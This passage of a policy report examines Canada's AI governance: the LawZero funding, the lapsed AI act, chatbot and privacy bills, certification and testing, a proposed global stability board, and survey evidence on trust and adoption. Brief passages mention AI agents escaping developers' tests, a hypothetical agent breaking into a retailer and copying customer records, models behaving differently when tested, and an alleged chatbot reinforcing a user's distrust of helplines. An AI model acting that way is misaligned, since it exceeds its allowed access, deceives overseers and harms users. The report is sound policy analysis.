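The government's largest commitment to safety came after the strategy. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that it would receive up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. Canada's share is $150 million, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026).

Riehl reported in September that LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and its own computing capacity in Canada, which two Canadian data centre companies will help provide. Solomon defended the investment partly by saying that it strengthens Canada's "sovereign AI capacity". So some of this safety money will also support the industry the strategy is meant to build. Press reports mention no conditions, so it is unclear whether LawZero has to meet milestones or publish its results, or whether the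 government may use what LawZero builds.

The government is thus putting three times as much new money into one research organization, LawZero, as into the institute that is supposed to evaluate everyone's models. That may be a good bet, because a method for building safe AI would be worth far more than $150 million. But the money backs Scientist AI, LawZero's design for an AI system that predicts without pursuing goals, and it gives the government no new way to find out what other developers are doing.

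Growth spending has risen since June too. In October Ottawa announced that it would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere. The November budget added $1 billion for AI in federal departments and services, according to Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*. The safety share depends heavily on which of these sums one includes:

| What the total includes | Safety money | Total | Safety share |
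|---|---|---|---|
| New lines in the strategy | $50 million | $2.36 billion | 2.1% |
| The above and Canada's part of the LawZero money | $200 million | $2.51 billion | 8.0% |
| The above and the Cohere investment | $200 million | $4.11 billion | 4.9% |
| The above and AI in federal departments | $200 million | $5.11 billion | 3.9% |

The last two rows need some caution. Ottawa expects to own part of Cohere in return for its money and could make a profit, whereas it won't get back a research grant to LawZero. The Cohere investment may also come from the $500 million growth fund, in which case the final total counts it twice and the share should be 4.3 percent. Departments may also spend some of their $1 billion on testing and security. On any of these counts, though, safety receives less than a tenth of the money.

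The budget does not seem to have done much to change this. In *A safe and sovereign Canada* (2026), the budget chapter on security, the Government of Canada says it is advancing the "safe and responsible use" of AI. The new measures it lists at the start of the chapter include safer online spaces for children, but none concerns frontier AI.

### The AI law that lapsed in 2025

Canada came closest to a general law on AI with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Trudeau's government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also dealt with consumer privacy. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition to later regulations. After much criticism of this gap, the industry minister proposed amendments in late 2023. They named classes of high-impact systems, such as hiring systems, and added duties for developers of general-purpose models like those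 behind ChatGPT.

A company responsible for a high-impact system would have had to:

- assess the risks of harm and of biased results, and reduce them
- monitor whether its safeguards worked, and keep records
- publish a plain-language description of the system
- notify the government if the system caused material harm or was likely to.

The minister could have ordered an audit, or ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. A company that broke its duties would have faced a fine of up to $10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. For the worst offences, such as recklessly releasing a system that caused serious injury, the maximum fine would have been $25 million or 5 percent of revenue, and individuals could have gone to prison.

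The act would not have created the licences that Bengio wants, since companies would have judged their own risks and needed nobody's permission to release a model. It also suited catastrophic risk poorly, because it defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to individuals, which covers a rejected job applicant more clearly than an attack on a power grid. The proposed duties for general-purpose models applied mainly when a company put a model on the market, so they might have missed an agent that broke out of its developer's tests, as some did in the summer of 2026. Even so, the act would have let a federal official demand records from AI companies, a power that no law written for AI gives a federal official today.

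A House of Commons committee was still studying the bill on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was prorogued. Prorogation ended the session and with it the unfinished government bills, including the Online Harms Act, a separate bill on social media. Carney's government has since introduced new bills on privacy and online safety, but AI for All contains no replacement for the AI act.

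### The privacy and online safety bills

ISED promised both laws in the strategy, and the government introduced them within weeks. The privacy bill, introduced in mid-June, would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and set higher standards for organizations that handle children's data, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026).

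The online safety bill, C-34, covers social media and chatbots. It would require platforms to keep out children under 16, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). Companies that run AI chatbots would have a duty to act "responsibly", according to *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (The Canadian Press, 2026). They would have to lower the risk that a chatbot produces harmful content, and have a protocol for users who talk about suicide, self-harm or violence. A new digital safety regulator would oversee the rules.

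Parliament was moving slowly on C-34 in the autumn. The justice minister tabled a statement on how it affects constitutional rights on 19 October, according to the Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026). Griffin's *'Waiting too long'* (2026) reports that four days later, the bill on children's safety on social media was still waiting for its second-reading debate, in which members of Parliament (MPs) consider a bill's general principle. Griffin calls it the Safe Social Media Act but is apparently describing C-34. After that debate, the bill would still need committee study, a final vote in the House and passage through the Senate. News searches in early December found no report that either this bill or the privacy bill had become law.

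The Canadian Press reported that the regulator would take about 18 months to set up, so even if Parliament passed the bill quickly, in June 2027, the regulator would not be ready until around the end of 2028. That would be four and a half years after the first version of ChatGPT with a voice that could pass for human. Chatbots will have changed a great deal by then, so the regulator's effectiveness will depend heavily on whether it can update its rules without going back to Parliament.

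Safety advocates broadly welcomed the bill but wanted more. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the nonprofit AI Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that its value would depend on the details. He wanted chatbots to be required to recognize signs of distress, direct users to help and end the conversation. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, said that chatbots tend to agree with users because people like that, which can be dangerous for someone with delusions. A crisis protocol would miss this danger if the person never mentioned suicide.

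Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI in California over her daughter Alice's death by suicide in Montréal in July 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT at first told Alice to seek help but later reinforced her distrust of helplines. No court has tested the allegations. Carrier wants a judge to order independent safety audits of OpenAI, which goes further than anything in the published descriptions of C-34.

### Does any rule bind frontier developers?

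Frontier developers must obey Canadian law like anyone else. Federal privacy law already applies to foreign companies that collect Canadians' data in the course of business, and people can sue a company whose carelessness harms them. If C-34 passes, OpenAI and its competitors will also have duties as chatbot operators. These rules cover what a company does with data or what its product tells users, but not whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

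Suppose a foreign developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into a Canadian retailer's computers and copies its customer records. If the theft creates a real risk of significant harm, the retailer must report it to the privacy commissioner and tell its customers. The retailer could also sue the developer. But no federal AI law would require the developer to tell Ottawa what the agent had done, whether it might do so again, or how it had behaved in earlier tests, even if officials asked.

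The strictest federal rules on AI apply to the government itself. Since 2020, a Treasury Board directive has required departments to assess the likely impact of a system before using it to make or support decisions about people. Systems with greater potential impact need stronger safeguards, so one that helps decide on benefits needs more review than one that sorts mail. The directive protects people from badly used software, but it does not apply to the companies that train frontier models.

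Solomon's answers also suggest that no bill on frontier AI is imminent. When reporters asked him on 23 September whether Canada was taking a leading role in efforts to set up a global board on AI, he pointed to domestic legislation, including the proposed chatbot rules, and to the LawZero money. Neither commitment restricts what a frontier developer may train or release.

### Certification, standards, labels and tests

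Where the government has no binding rules, it relies on voluntary measures for companies. It promises four in its strategy, and they check very different things.

| Measure | What it can verify | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Canada Trusted AI Certification | That a product or company met set criteria when assessed | Promised in June 2026, without criteria or a date |
| Technical standards | Nothing by themselves, but they give assessors something to check against | Some exist; ISED promises to renew funding for more |
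| Labels on AI-generated content | That a particular tool produced the content, if its maker cooperates | Methods exist; ISED promises to "work on" them |
| Model evaluations | That a model can do certain things, or did not do them in a set of tests | The safety institute exists and is due to expand |

ISED intends the certification program to help Canadians recognize trustworthy AI products. Riehl noted that the government gave no details of the program at the launch, and the label's meaning will depend almost entirely on those details. An assessor could check whether the company keeps records and has someone responsible for risk. Companies can already obtain that kind of certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The assessor could instead test the product itself. This would give customers more information, but the results would go out of date faster, since a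 bookkeeping agent, for example, might run on a different model two months after it was certified.

Standards are further along. ISED says Canada published the world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI in 2025, and it wants to use standards as a basis for testing and certification. Certification would mean very little without standards, because two assessors could approve the same product for different reasons.

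For labels, ISED mentions watermarking, which hides a signal in AI-generated text, images or sound. In one common method for text, a secret rule divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half each time it chooses. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a detector can count the favoured words. In a 200-word passage, ordinary writing would contain about 100 of them, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in ten million. Another program can remove the pattern by rewording the passage, and someone who wants to deceive people can use a model that adds no watermark. A label can therefore show that a cooperative company's tool made an image, but a missing label doesn't show that the image is genuine, which limits the method against the election deepfakes that worry the government most.

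Model evaluations come closest to Bengio and Hadfield's concerns. ISED has asked the safety institute for "transparent evaluations", which suggests that the public may see some results. An evaluator might give a model a series of locked-down computer systems and record how many it can break into. A successful break-in shows that the model has this ability, but a model that fails might have succeeded with different instructions.

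Good test results also give only limited assurance of safety. If an agent completes 300 independent test tasks without doing anything harmful, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its true rate of harmful actions is below about 3 in 300, or 1 percent. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rate within that bound could still mean up to 100 harmful actions a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 test tasks with no harmful actions, and even then the result would hold only if the agent behaved the same way in real use. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly behave differently in tests than in real use.

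The institute also needs access to the models. ISED says that Canada will "proactively work with frontier AI companies", but this depends on the companies agreeing. A company might share one model before release to get free expert testing, but withhold the one it was most worried about. The federal government also relied on goodwill in 2023, when it published a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI. Cohere was among the first to sign. Signatories promise to assess risks and test their systems, but face no penalty if they don't.

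### The September statement on frontier AI

Canada has supported much stronger measures abroad. On 22 September the Dutch government released a joint statement on frontier AI that Carney had signed. BNN Bloomberg counted 20 countries supporting it, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 plus the European Commission. Other signatories included the leaders of Germany, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore.

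The signatories said AI companies should have to test models before release and should let qualified outside experts examine them with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked members of the United Nations to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify that countries and companies follow them, and call governments together when AI capabilities pass agreed thresholds.

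The first request is similar to part of what Bengio asked of the UN Security Council the next day. But the statement is not binding, and it does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. Canada or any other signatory could do so by passing a law. Carney has in effect endorsed such a rule, but his government has not proposed it to Parliament.

Stanciuc also notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. They include the two countries with the most advanced AI companies and four of the seven members of the G7, the group of rich democracies where Canada has most of its influence on this subject.

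### The global stability board

Carney has proposed a "technology stability board". He told Bloomberg in September that a body "along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense", as quoted in The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The Group of 20 large economies (G20) created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018.

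Carney and Solomon have not published a design for the new board, so the best guide to its likely powers is the existing Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It looks for dangers in the financial system, agrees on standards and reviews whether members have adopted them. It cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. For example, the FSB has listed RBC and TD among the banks whose failure could damage the world economy, but the power to make them hold extra capital belongs to Canada's own banking regulator.

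An AI board on these lines might work as follows:

1. A national safety institute finds that a new model can do something dangerous, such as break into industrial control systems without help.
2. It warns the board, which passes the warning to the other members.
3. The members agree on a safeguard that developers should adopt.
4. Each country's regulator imposes the safeguard under its own law.
5. The board checks which countries have done so, and publishes the results.

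Canada could already take part in the first three steps, and von der Leyen has said she wants to work with Canada and others on evaluation and early warning. The fourth step would be a problem because Canada has no regulator with legal power over frontier developers. Bank supervisors had decades of national law behind them when the Financial Stability Board began, whereas Canada would be joining an international AI board before it had built a comparable system at home.

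The idea has some support, but the politics of the G7 are difficult. Solomon said in September that he had discussed a safety organization with his counterparts, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). France holds the G7 presidency in 2026, and its finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that calls to slow AI down serve the interests of American AI companies. The United States is due to take over the presidency in 2027, and its president, Donald Trump, has dismissed the warnings about AI as a hoax. In September Trump had company executives sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

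Other leaders also have plans. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement during the United Kingdom's presidency of the G20. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports this but argues that the effort needs both the United States and China. On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for an international framework with independent oversight by next year. These plans could merge, with Carney's board becoming the technical arm of a wider agreement, or they could compete for the attention of the same few officials. A reluctant government could then delay by saying it prefers whichever plan is furthest from completion.

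The board was still a proposal on 3 December, when Solomon told reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

### Acting through allies or at home

The government has good reasons to prefer international action. Most frontier developers are foreign, and a model that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a Canadian hospital regardless of Canadian law. Canada is also a small market, so if it alone demanded proof of safety, a developer might release its new model everywhere else and leave Canadian firms waiting. A developer could not easily ignore a rule that Canada shared with Europe, Japan and the United Kingdom. Shared testing also saves money, because few countries can afford to examine every frontier model alone. Canada already works with Australia's AI safety institute on evaluation.

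Solomon also said "we've already taken a lot of action" as models approached the frontier, pointing to the safety institute's $50 million. He said no single country was trying to take credit for the stability board. This is sensible diplomacy, but it makes it hard to hold any one government responsible if the talks fail.

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, distrusts rules that the biggest developers help to write. He objected when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked Washington to relax antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. Gomez warned that a few Silicon Valley firms would "pull up the ladder behind them", and wanted more groups involved and more attention to AI as it exists today. He also called numerical estimates of the risk of human extinction misleading, since they are guesses. His warning about large firms is fair, but it concerns who should write the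 rules, and it gives Canada a reason to write some itself so that smaller developers like Cohere have a say.

Canadian critics have mostly asked for stronger domestic rules on harms that people can already see. Griffin reports that young people are among those who want a tougher social media bill, and Tessari L'Allié thinks chatbot rules would probably have saved many lives. Wells and Adeyemi, two members of the 2025 task force, asked for bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. These requests don't depend on an international agreement, since Parliament can regulate products sold in Canada.

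The European Union regulated AI without waiting for the United States or China. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state. Canada has a smaller economy than either, so it has less power to impose new requirements. But it could ask for the reports companies already prepare for Europe and California, which would cost them little and give them hardly any reason to avoid Canada.

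Not all the relevant companies are abroad, either. ISED itself describes Cohere, a Canadian company, as one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world. A Canadian law would apply to Cohere directly, so the government would be regulating a company in which it had agreed to invest. That may make ministers less keen to legislate. It is also a good reason to give the job to a regulator that does not answer to the minister responsible for the investment.

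The case for waiting is strongest for licences and bans, which could drive a developer out of a small market and which work poorly unless many countries adopt them. It is weakest for incident reports and a register of advanced models like the one Hadfield has proposed, since Canada could require both now and would need much the same information from developers to be a useful member of Carney's board.

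## Do safety rules help or hinder adoption?

Some safety rules probably help adoption, others probably hinder it, and many would barely affect it. Most Canadian firms that have no plans to use AI say it is irrelevant to what they sell, and safeguards would not change that. The government's argument is strongest in fields such as health care, where worries about privacy and security hold firms back. It is weakest for rules on frontier developers, because few business owners would notice those rules.

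ISED writes in the AI for All strategy that trust is "not a brake on innovation" and that a country which protects its people can "move faster, not slower". Hardly anyone thinks trust slows innovation. The dispute is about the rules that are supposed to produce it. For those rules to speed up adoption, four things have to happen in turn:

1. A safeguard makes AI safer.
2. People notice.
3. They trust AI more as a result.
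4. Firms adopt AI that they would otherwise have avoided.

If any link fails, the rule may still prevent harm, but it won't raise adoption. Its costs arrive either way.

### A clinic and a bakery

A simple example shows when the chain holds. All the numbers are invented. A clinic is considering software that writes up doctors' notes. A good product would save it $20,000 a year, while a bad one would leak patient records and cost it $30,000. The clinic can't tell them apart, and half the products on the market are bad:

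0.5 × $20,000 − 0.5 × $30,000 = −$5,000

The clinic expects to lose money, so it buys nothing. Now suppose a certification scheme tests the products and only one certified product in ten is bad:

0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $15,000

The clinic now buys, and would still buy if certification added $5,000 to the price. Economists call this the used-car problem. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one are reluctant to buy either, so an honest inspection helps sellers of good cars as well as buyers.

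A bakery that expects AI to save it $300 a year and sees no danger in it will not adopt it if a rule adds $500 of paperwork. Certification makes no difference to a bakery that has no use for AI.

The example also shows how misplaced trust can cause harm. Suppose the government advertises the label heavily but the inspectors check very little, so half the certified products still leak. The clinic believes the label, buys, and loses $5,000 on average, so adoption and harm both rise.

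### The evidence on trust

The government's evidence that Canadians distrust AI comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 48,340 people in 47 countries, collected between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The researchers matched each country's sample to its population by age, gender and region. They randomly assigned people to answer questions about AI in general, generative AI, AI in health care or AI in human resources. The trust score combines seven answers, such as how willing people are to rely on an AI system's output or share information with it. KPMG, which sells AI services, helped pay for the survey, but the university team ran it independently.

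Canada ranked 42nd for trust in AI and 44th for AI training and literacy, and 25th and 28th respectively among the 30 advanced economies, according to KPMG's *Canada lagging global peers in AI trust and literacy* (2025). Of the 1,025 people surveyed in Canada, 34 percent were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 percent across advanced economies.

The trust rank makes Canada look more unusual than it is. Canada's average trust score was 3.6 out of 7, and 12 other countries scored within a tenth of a point of that. With a sample this size, the 34 percent could easily be off by three points, which is enough to move Canada several places. Canadians trust AI less than most people in the survey, but about as much as Australians, Swedes and the Dutch.

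Gillespie and colleagues also modelled which attitudes are associated with trust in AI. The strongest predictor by far was the combined belief that current laws and safeguards are adequate and that the institutions developing and using AI will act in the public interest. It had a weight of 0.62 in the model, compared with 0.23 for expecting benefits from AI, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for concern about AI's risks. This is the best support the government has for the third link, since people who feel protected trust AI more.

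Gillespie and colleagues warn that their data cannot show cause and effect, because everyone answered all the questions at one time. Someone who generally trusts institutions may trust both the law and AI without one causing the other. Parliament can change the law much more easily than it can change what Canadians think of large technology companies.

The second link, getting people to notice the rules, looks weaker. In KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the Canadian answers, 92 percent of respondents were unaware of any law or policy on AI in Canada, even though federal privacy law already covered AI companies that collect personal data. Three-quarters wanted regulation, so a new law might be popular, but it would reassure people only if they knew it existed.

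Adopting an AI law did not by itself reassure the German public. The share of Germans who thought current AI safeguards were adequate fell from 41 percent in 2022 to 31 percent in the latest survey, although the European Union had adopted its AI Act in between. None of the Act's duties applied yet when people answered, so they may feel better protected later.

### Adoption has risen while trust has fallen

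People who trust AI tend to use it more. The correlation in the Melbourne survey was 0.48, so trust statistically accounts for about 23 percent of the variation in use. This correlation fits the government's argument, but it would also appear if using AI made people trust it, or if education encouraged both.

The trend over time doesn't fit nearly as well. Gillespie and colleagues had asked many of the same questions in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. These were the Canadian answers:

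| Measure in Canada | 2022 | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who say their organization uses AI | 20% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 34% | 58% |
| Willingness to rely on AI (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Belief that AI is trustworthy (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Belief that current safeguards are adequate (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Reported use at work rose sharply while every measure of trust fell, probably because AI became much more useful and easier to get, which outweighed people's doubts. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that using AI may itself have lowered trust, because people who work with these tools see them make mistakes.

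Low trust did not stop adoption, but the government could reply that adoption would have risen faster if trust had held up, and the survey can't rule that out. The 62 percent figure can't be compared directly with the adoption rate, because large organizations employ many people and so weigh heavily in a survey of employees.

Another gap is that the survey asked members of the public, while the adoption target counts businesses. Prime Minister Carney said at the launch that before using AI, Canadians must trust that "our children will be protected". A wholesaler choosing software to forecast orders would have little reason to care about this, though a parent choosing a chatbot for a child certainly would.

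### Why firms say they do not use AI

Statistics Canada has asked businesses directly. Its survey for Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) drew 9,494 responses in July and early August 2025. Two-thirds of businesses had no plans to use AI in the next 12 months. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason for having no plans to use AI | Share of these businesses |
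|---|---|
| Not relevant to their goods or services | 78.1% |
| Lack of knowledge of what AI can do | 11.3% |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 8.1% |
| Technology not mature enough | 7.6% |
| Too expensive | 4.7% |
| Lack of skilled workers | 4.6% |
| Concerns about bias | 3.2% |
| Laws and regulations | 2.2% |

The government's claim that 78 percent of firms without AI see no benefit in it for what they sell comes from the first row, but the answer these firms chose was that AI is "not relevant". A firm that can't see a benefit might need a better explanation, but that isn't needed if the firm has no use for AI. Statistics Canada offered a separate answer for firms that didn't know what AI could do, and only 11.3 percent chose it.

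ISED calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption. A constraint is binding if removing other obstacles achieves nothing until it is gone. Low trust doesn't fit that description for most of these firms.

In spring 2026, 13.4 percent of businesses told Statistics Canada that cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited their use of AI. If none of them used AI yet and good safeguards persuaded them all to start, adoption would rise from 19.2 to 32.6 percent, closing about a third of the gap to the 60 percent target. The true effect would be much smaller, since some of these businesses already use AI and others have additional reasons not to.

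The government has two good replies. First, people who don't know what AI can do may not realize that they don't know. A plumber might call AI irrelevant without having seen a program that drafts quotes from photographs. This supports ISED's view that firms need practical examples, though the problem would then be literacy, not trust. Second, a firm may call AI irrelevant because its customers would refuse it. A therapist whose clients would never let software listen to a session might well give that answer, and the survey would then miss distrust that is holding the firm back.

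The best reply is that trust becomes important later, once a firm has found a use for AI. The 2026 survey supports this. Cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited AI use at 30.9 percent of businesses in information and cultural industries, which have the highest adoption rate in the country. The share was 30.0 percent among businesses with 100 or more employees, compared with 11.6 percent among those with one to four. The larger firms were also about half as likely as the smallest to call AI irrelevant. Firms seem to run into these obstacles when they seriously try to use AI.

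The government's argument holds in health care, where 26.4 percent of businesses cited cybersecurity or privacy, about twice the national share. Patient records are sensitive, leaks are damaging, and these businesses, like the clinic in the example, can't inspect the software themselves. The government has chosen health for its first AI mission.

### Trust is not the same as safety

A policy can change how much people trust AI without changing how trustworthy it is, and vice versa. For example, an advertising campaign could raise trust without making any system safer. A rule requiring frontier developers to protect their models from theft could prevent a disaster without changing any small business's opinion of AI.

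A small firm usually buys AI as part of something else, such as bookkeeping software, and may not know which company developed the underlying model. If Canada required that developer to report incidents or submit its models for testing, the firm would probably never hear of it. Rules on frontier developers therefore tend not to increase adoption among small firms, however much they reduce risk.

Frontier rules could still protect adoption by preventing an AI disaster that would scare customers away. Few airline passengers know the rules on aircraft maintenance, but many would stop flying if planes kept crashing. The argument is sensible, but surveys of current attitudes can't test it. It also justifies a rule by the harm it prevents, so the government has to show that the rule works, not only that the public likes it.

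More trust in AI isn't always better. KPMG reports that 55 percent of the Canadian sample had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. A business that wants fewer mistakes may need its staff to trust AI less on some tasks. An honest safety program would sometimes warn people that a popular product is unreliable, and adoption of that product should fall as a result.

The government's promised certification program could serve either purpose. Across all 47 countries surveyed, 83 percent of people said that various assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system. The right to keep their data out of the system was the most popular assurance, at 86 percent, and checks by an independent third party were the least popular, at 74 percent. The questions were hypothetical, and people gave up nothing by agreeing, but the answers suggest that a certificate would work better if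 it guaranteed something people can use, such as a way to opt out, than if it only showed that an assessor had approved the product.

### How rules can hold firms back

Rules can slow adoption through uncertainty, delay and, most simply, cost. A risk assessment takes about as much work for a firm with five employees as for one with 5,000, so it uses up a larger share of the small firm's gain from adopting AI. The adoption target counts every business equally, so rules that deter small firms would lower the count substantially even if they hardly affected GDP.

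Unclear rules can hinder a firm more than a known fee, because it can budget for the fee but not for a duty that nobody has defined. The first version of Canada's lapsed AI bill didn't define "high-impact" systems, so a company building a hiring tool had to guess whether its system would count as one.

Few Canadian firms cite the law as their main obstacle to using AI. In 2025, 2.2 percent of businesses with no plans to use AI cited laws and regulations as a reason, or about 1.5 percent of all businesses. But in 2026, regulatory concerns limited AI use at 21.9 percent of businesses in information and cultural industries and 17.6 percent in health care and social assistance. Canada had no general AI law in either year, so these firms must have had other rules in mind, or rules they expected. Statistics Canada doesn't report whether they wanted fewer rules or clearer ones. A clear privacy law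 might help firms that want clearer rules but frustrate those that want fewer.

Surveys also understate some of the ways safety rules can hinder adoption. If a rule kept a foreign product out of Canada, many firms would never learn about the product, so they couldn't name the rule as a barrier.

If testing held back a new model for three months, Canadian firms could use the previous one in the meantime and Statistics Canada would still count them as users, so the delay would have little effect on the adoption rate. It would mainly hurt firms, such as software companies, that need the newest model to keep up with foreign rivals. It would do more damage if a developer didn't release the model in Canada at all.

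### Studies that test cause and effect

Experiments and before-and-after comparisons give better evidence than opinion surveys, and two of them support the worry that safety rules hinder adoption. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later joined Hadfield in arguing for an AI registry, and three colleagues ran an experiment on more than 1,000 American managers, reported in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022). Managers randomly chosen to receive information about possible AI rules attached more importance to issues such as safety and privacy, but they were also less inclined to adopt AI.

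Managers were randomly assigned to read about the rules, so the information itself must have caused the difference. But the experiment measured intentions, not purchases, and took place before ChatGPT was released. It also left out the increase in customer trust that the Canadian government expects rules to bring.

The other study, *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024), examined a real law, the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. It used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones before and after that date. European firms stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than they would have if they had followed the American trend.

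Part of that fall was intended, because lawmakers wanted firms to stop hoarding personal data. Still, AI systems often depend on such data, and the result shows that even a popular safeguard can make firms use less technology. It doesn't show that privacy law reduces AI adoption overall, because the researchers did not measure that and European adoption has since grown quickly.

### What Europe can and cannot show

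The EU has the world's best-known AI law, and its businesses use AI more than Canada's do, which seems to count against the view that rules prevent adoption. In 2025, 20 percent of EU firms with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 7.7 percent in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Denmark had the highest rate, at 42 percent.

The table shows business adoption alongside the Melbourne survey's measures of public trust and training. It includes the three EU countries with the highest adoption, two of the three with the lowest, and the two large economies that ISED compares with Canada.

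| Country | Public trust in AI (1 to 7) | People with AI training | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 3.8 | 34% | 42% |
| Finland | 3.2 | 31% | 37.8% |
| Sweden | 3.7 | 24% | 35% |
| Germany | 3.5 | 20% | 26% |
| France | 3.5 | 24% | 18% |
| Canada | 3.6 | 24% | 12.2% |
| Poland | 3.8 | 29% | 8.4% |
| Romania | 4.1 | 33% | 5.2% |

Finns trust AI less than people in any of the other 46 countries, yet Finland has the second-highest rate of business adoption in the EU. Romania has the lowest, although Romanians trust AI more than people in the other seven countries compared here. Germany scores slightly below Canada on both trust and training but has about twice Canada's adoption rate. National wealth and industry probably explain much of this, but if public distrust were the main barrier to business adoption, Finland should rank near the bottom.

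The figures for business use are not fully comparable. ISED's German and French figures are for small and medium-sized firms, and it names no source for them. The other European figures count firms with at least 10 employees that use any of several AI technologies. Statistics Canada includes the smallest employers and counts only AI used to produce goods or deliver services. Canada's rate has since risen to 19.2 percent, so Canada may be about a year behind the EU average.

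The comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act, because most of the Act did not yet apply when firms were surveyed. The EU's statistics agency, Eurostat, normally collects these answers early in the year. Only the first duties took effect in February 2025. They banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and required firms to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The heaviest duties for ordinary businesses, which cover high-risk uses such as hiring, were not due until August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that firms would need were late.

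Europe's lead therefore came before the rules that critics fear most. Denmark's adoption rate was already 27.6 percent in 2024 (Euronews, 2025). Adoption kept rising after the EU passed the AI Act, so the prospect of regulation didn't stop it, but nobody knows how fast it would have risen without that prospect. All EU countries share the AI Act and the same main privacy law, yet their adoption rates range from 5 to 42 percent, so something other than those laws must explain most of the difference.

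Across the EU, 10.5 percent of medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) gave lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, and 5.7 percent gave cost (Euronews, 2026). The shares citing lack of expertise were highest in Denmark (15.4 percent), Germany (14.6 percent) and Finland (14.0 percent), all of which have above-average adoption. As in Canada, firms seem to report obstacles most often where AI use is most advanced.

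*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a paper for the association of European chambers of commerce, found that smaller firms trailed larger ones in every country studied. According to its foreword, turning AI into measurable gains depends on skills, investment, data, infrastructure and organizational change. A European Commission survey published in October 2026 also found that high costs and skill shortages were blocking wider use, according to *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Of the small and mid-sized companies surveyed, 42 percent already used AI or automated management tools, a broader definition than Eurostat's. Most described their use as limited and experimental.

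Europe's experience shows that high adoption is possible under a strict privacy law, which is useful to a Canadian minister whose opponents predict that a privacy bill will ruin the AI industry. But that experience doesn't show that the law caused the adoption.

### Which safeguards would raise adoption?

Whether a safety rule helps or hinders adoption depends on who notices the safeguard and who pays for it. This is a judgment based on the evidence above, since no study has yet measured how any of these rules would affect adoption in Canada.

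| Safeguard | Likely effect on adoption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear privacy and security rules for sensitive data | Raises it in fields such as health care | These worries already limit use there |
| Certification that tests products | Raises it slightly | Helps firms that want AI but can't judge it |
| Clear liability when an AI agent makes a costly mistake | Raises it slightly | Buyers know who pays |
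| A register, incident reports or shared testing for frontier developers | Almost none | A few developers pay, and most firms never notice |
| A risk assessment for every business that uses AI | Lowers it, most of all among small firms | The cost is fixed and many gains are small |
| Broad duties that nobody has defined | Lowers it | Firms wait or avoid the risk |
| Licences that only Canada requires | Lowers it if developers stay away | Firms lose access to products |

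A rule's effect on adoption depends as much on its design as on its type. Certification would lower adoption if it were compulsory and expensive for every simple chatbot. A risk assessment required only for sensitive uses, such as hiring or diagnosis, would not apply to a bakery's chatbot and might reassure a clinic's patients. The EU's plan to put its heaviest duties on high-risk uses follows this logic.

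The government could test its argument fairly cheaply. It is about to spend $500 million on its regional program for AI adoption and commercialization. It could offer a randomly chosen half of the small firms that apply for help a list of certified products, give the other half the usual support, and count how many in each group were still using AI a year later. If the list made no difference, the government would have to justify certification by the harm it prevents.

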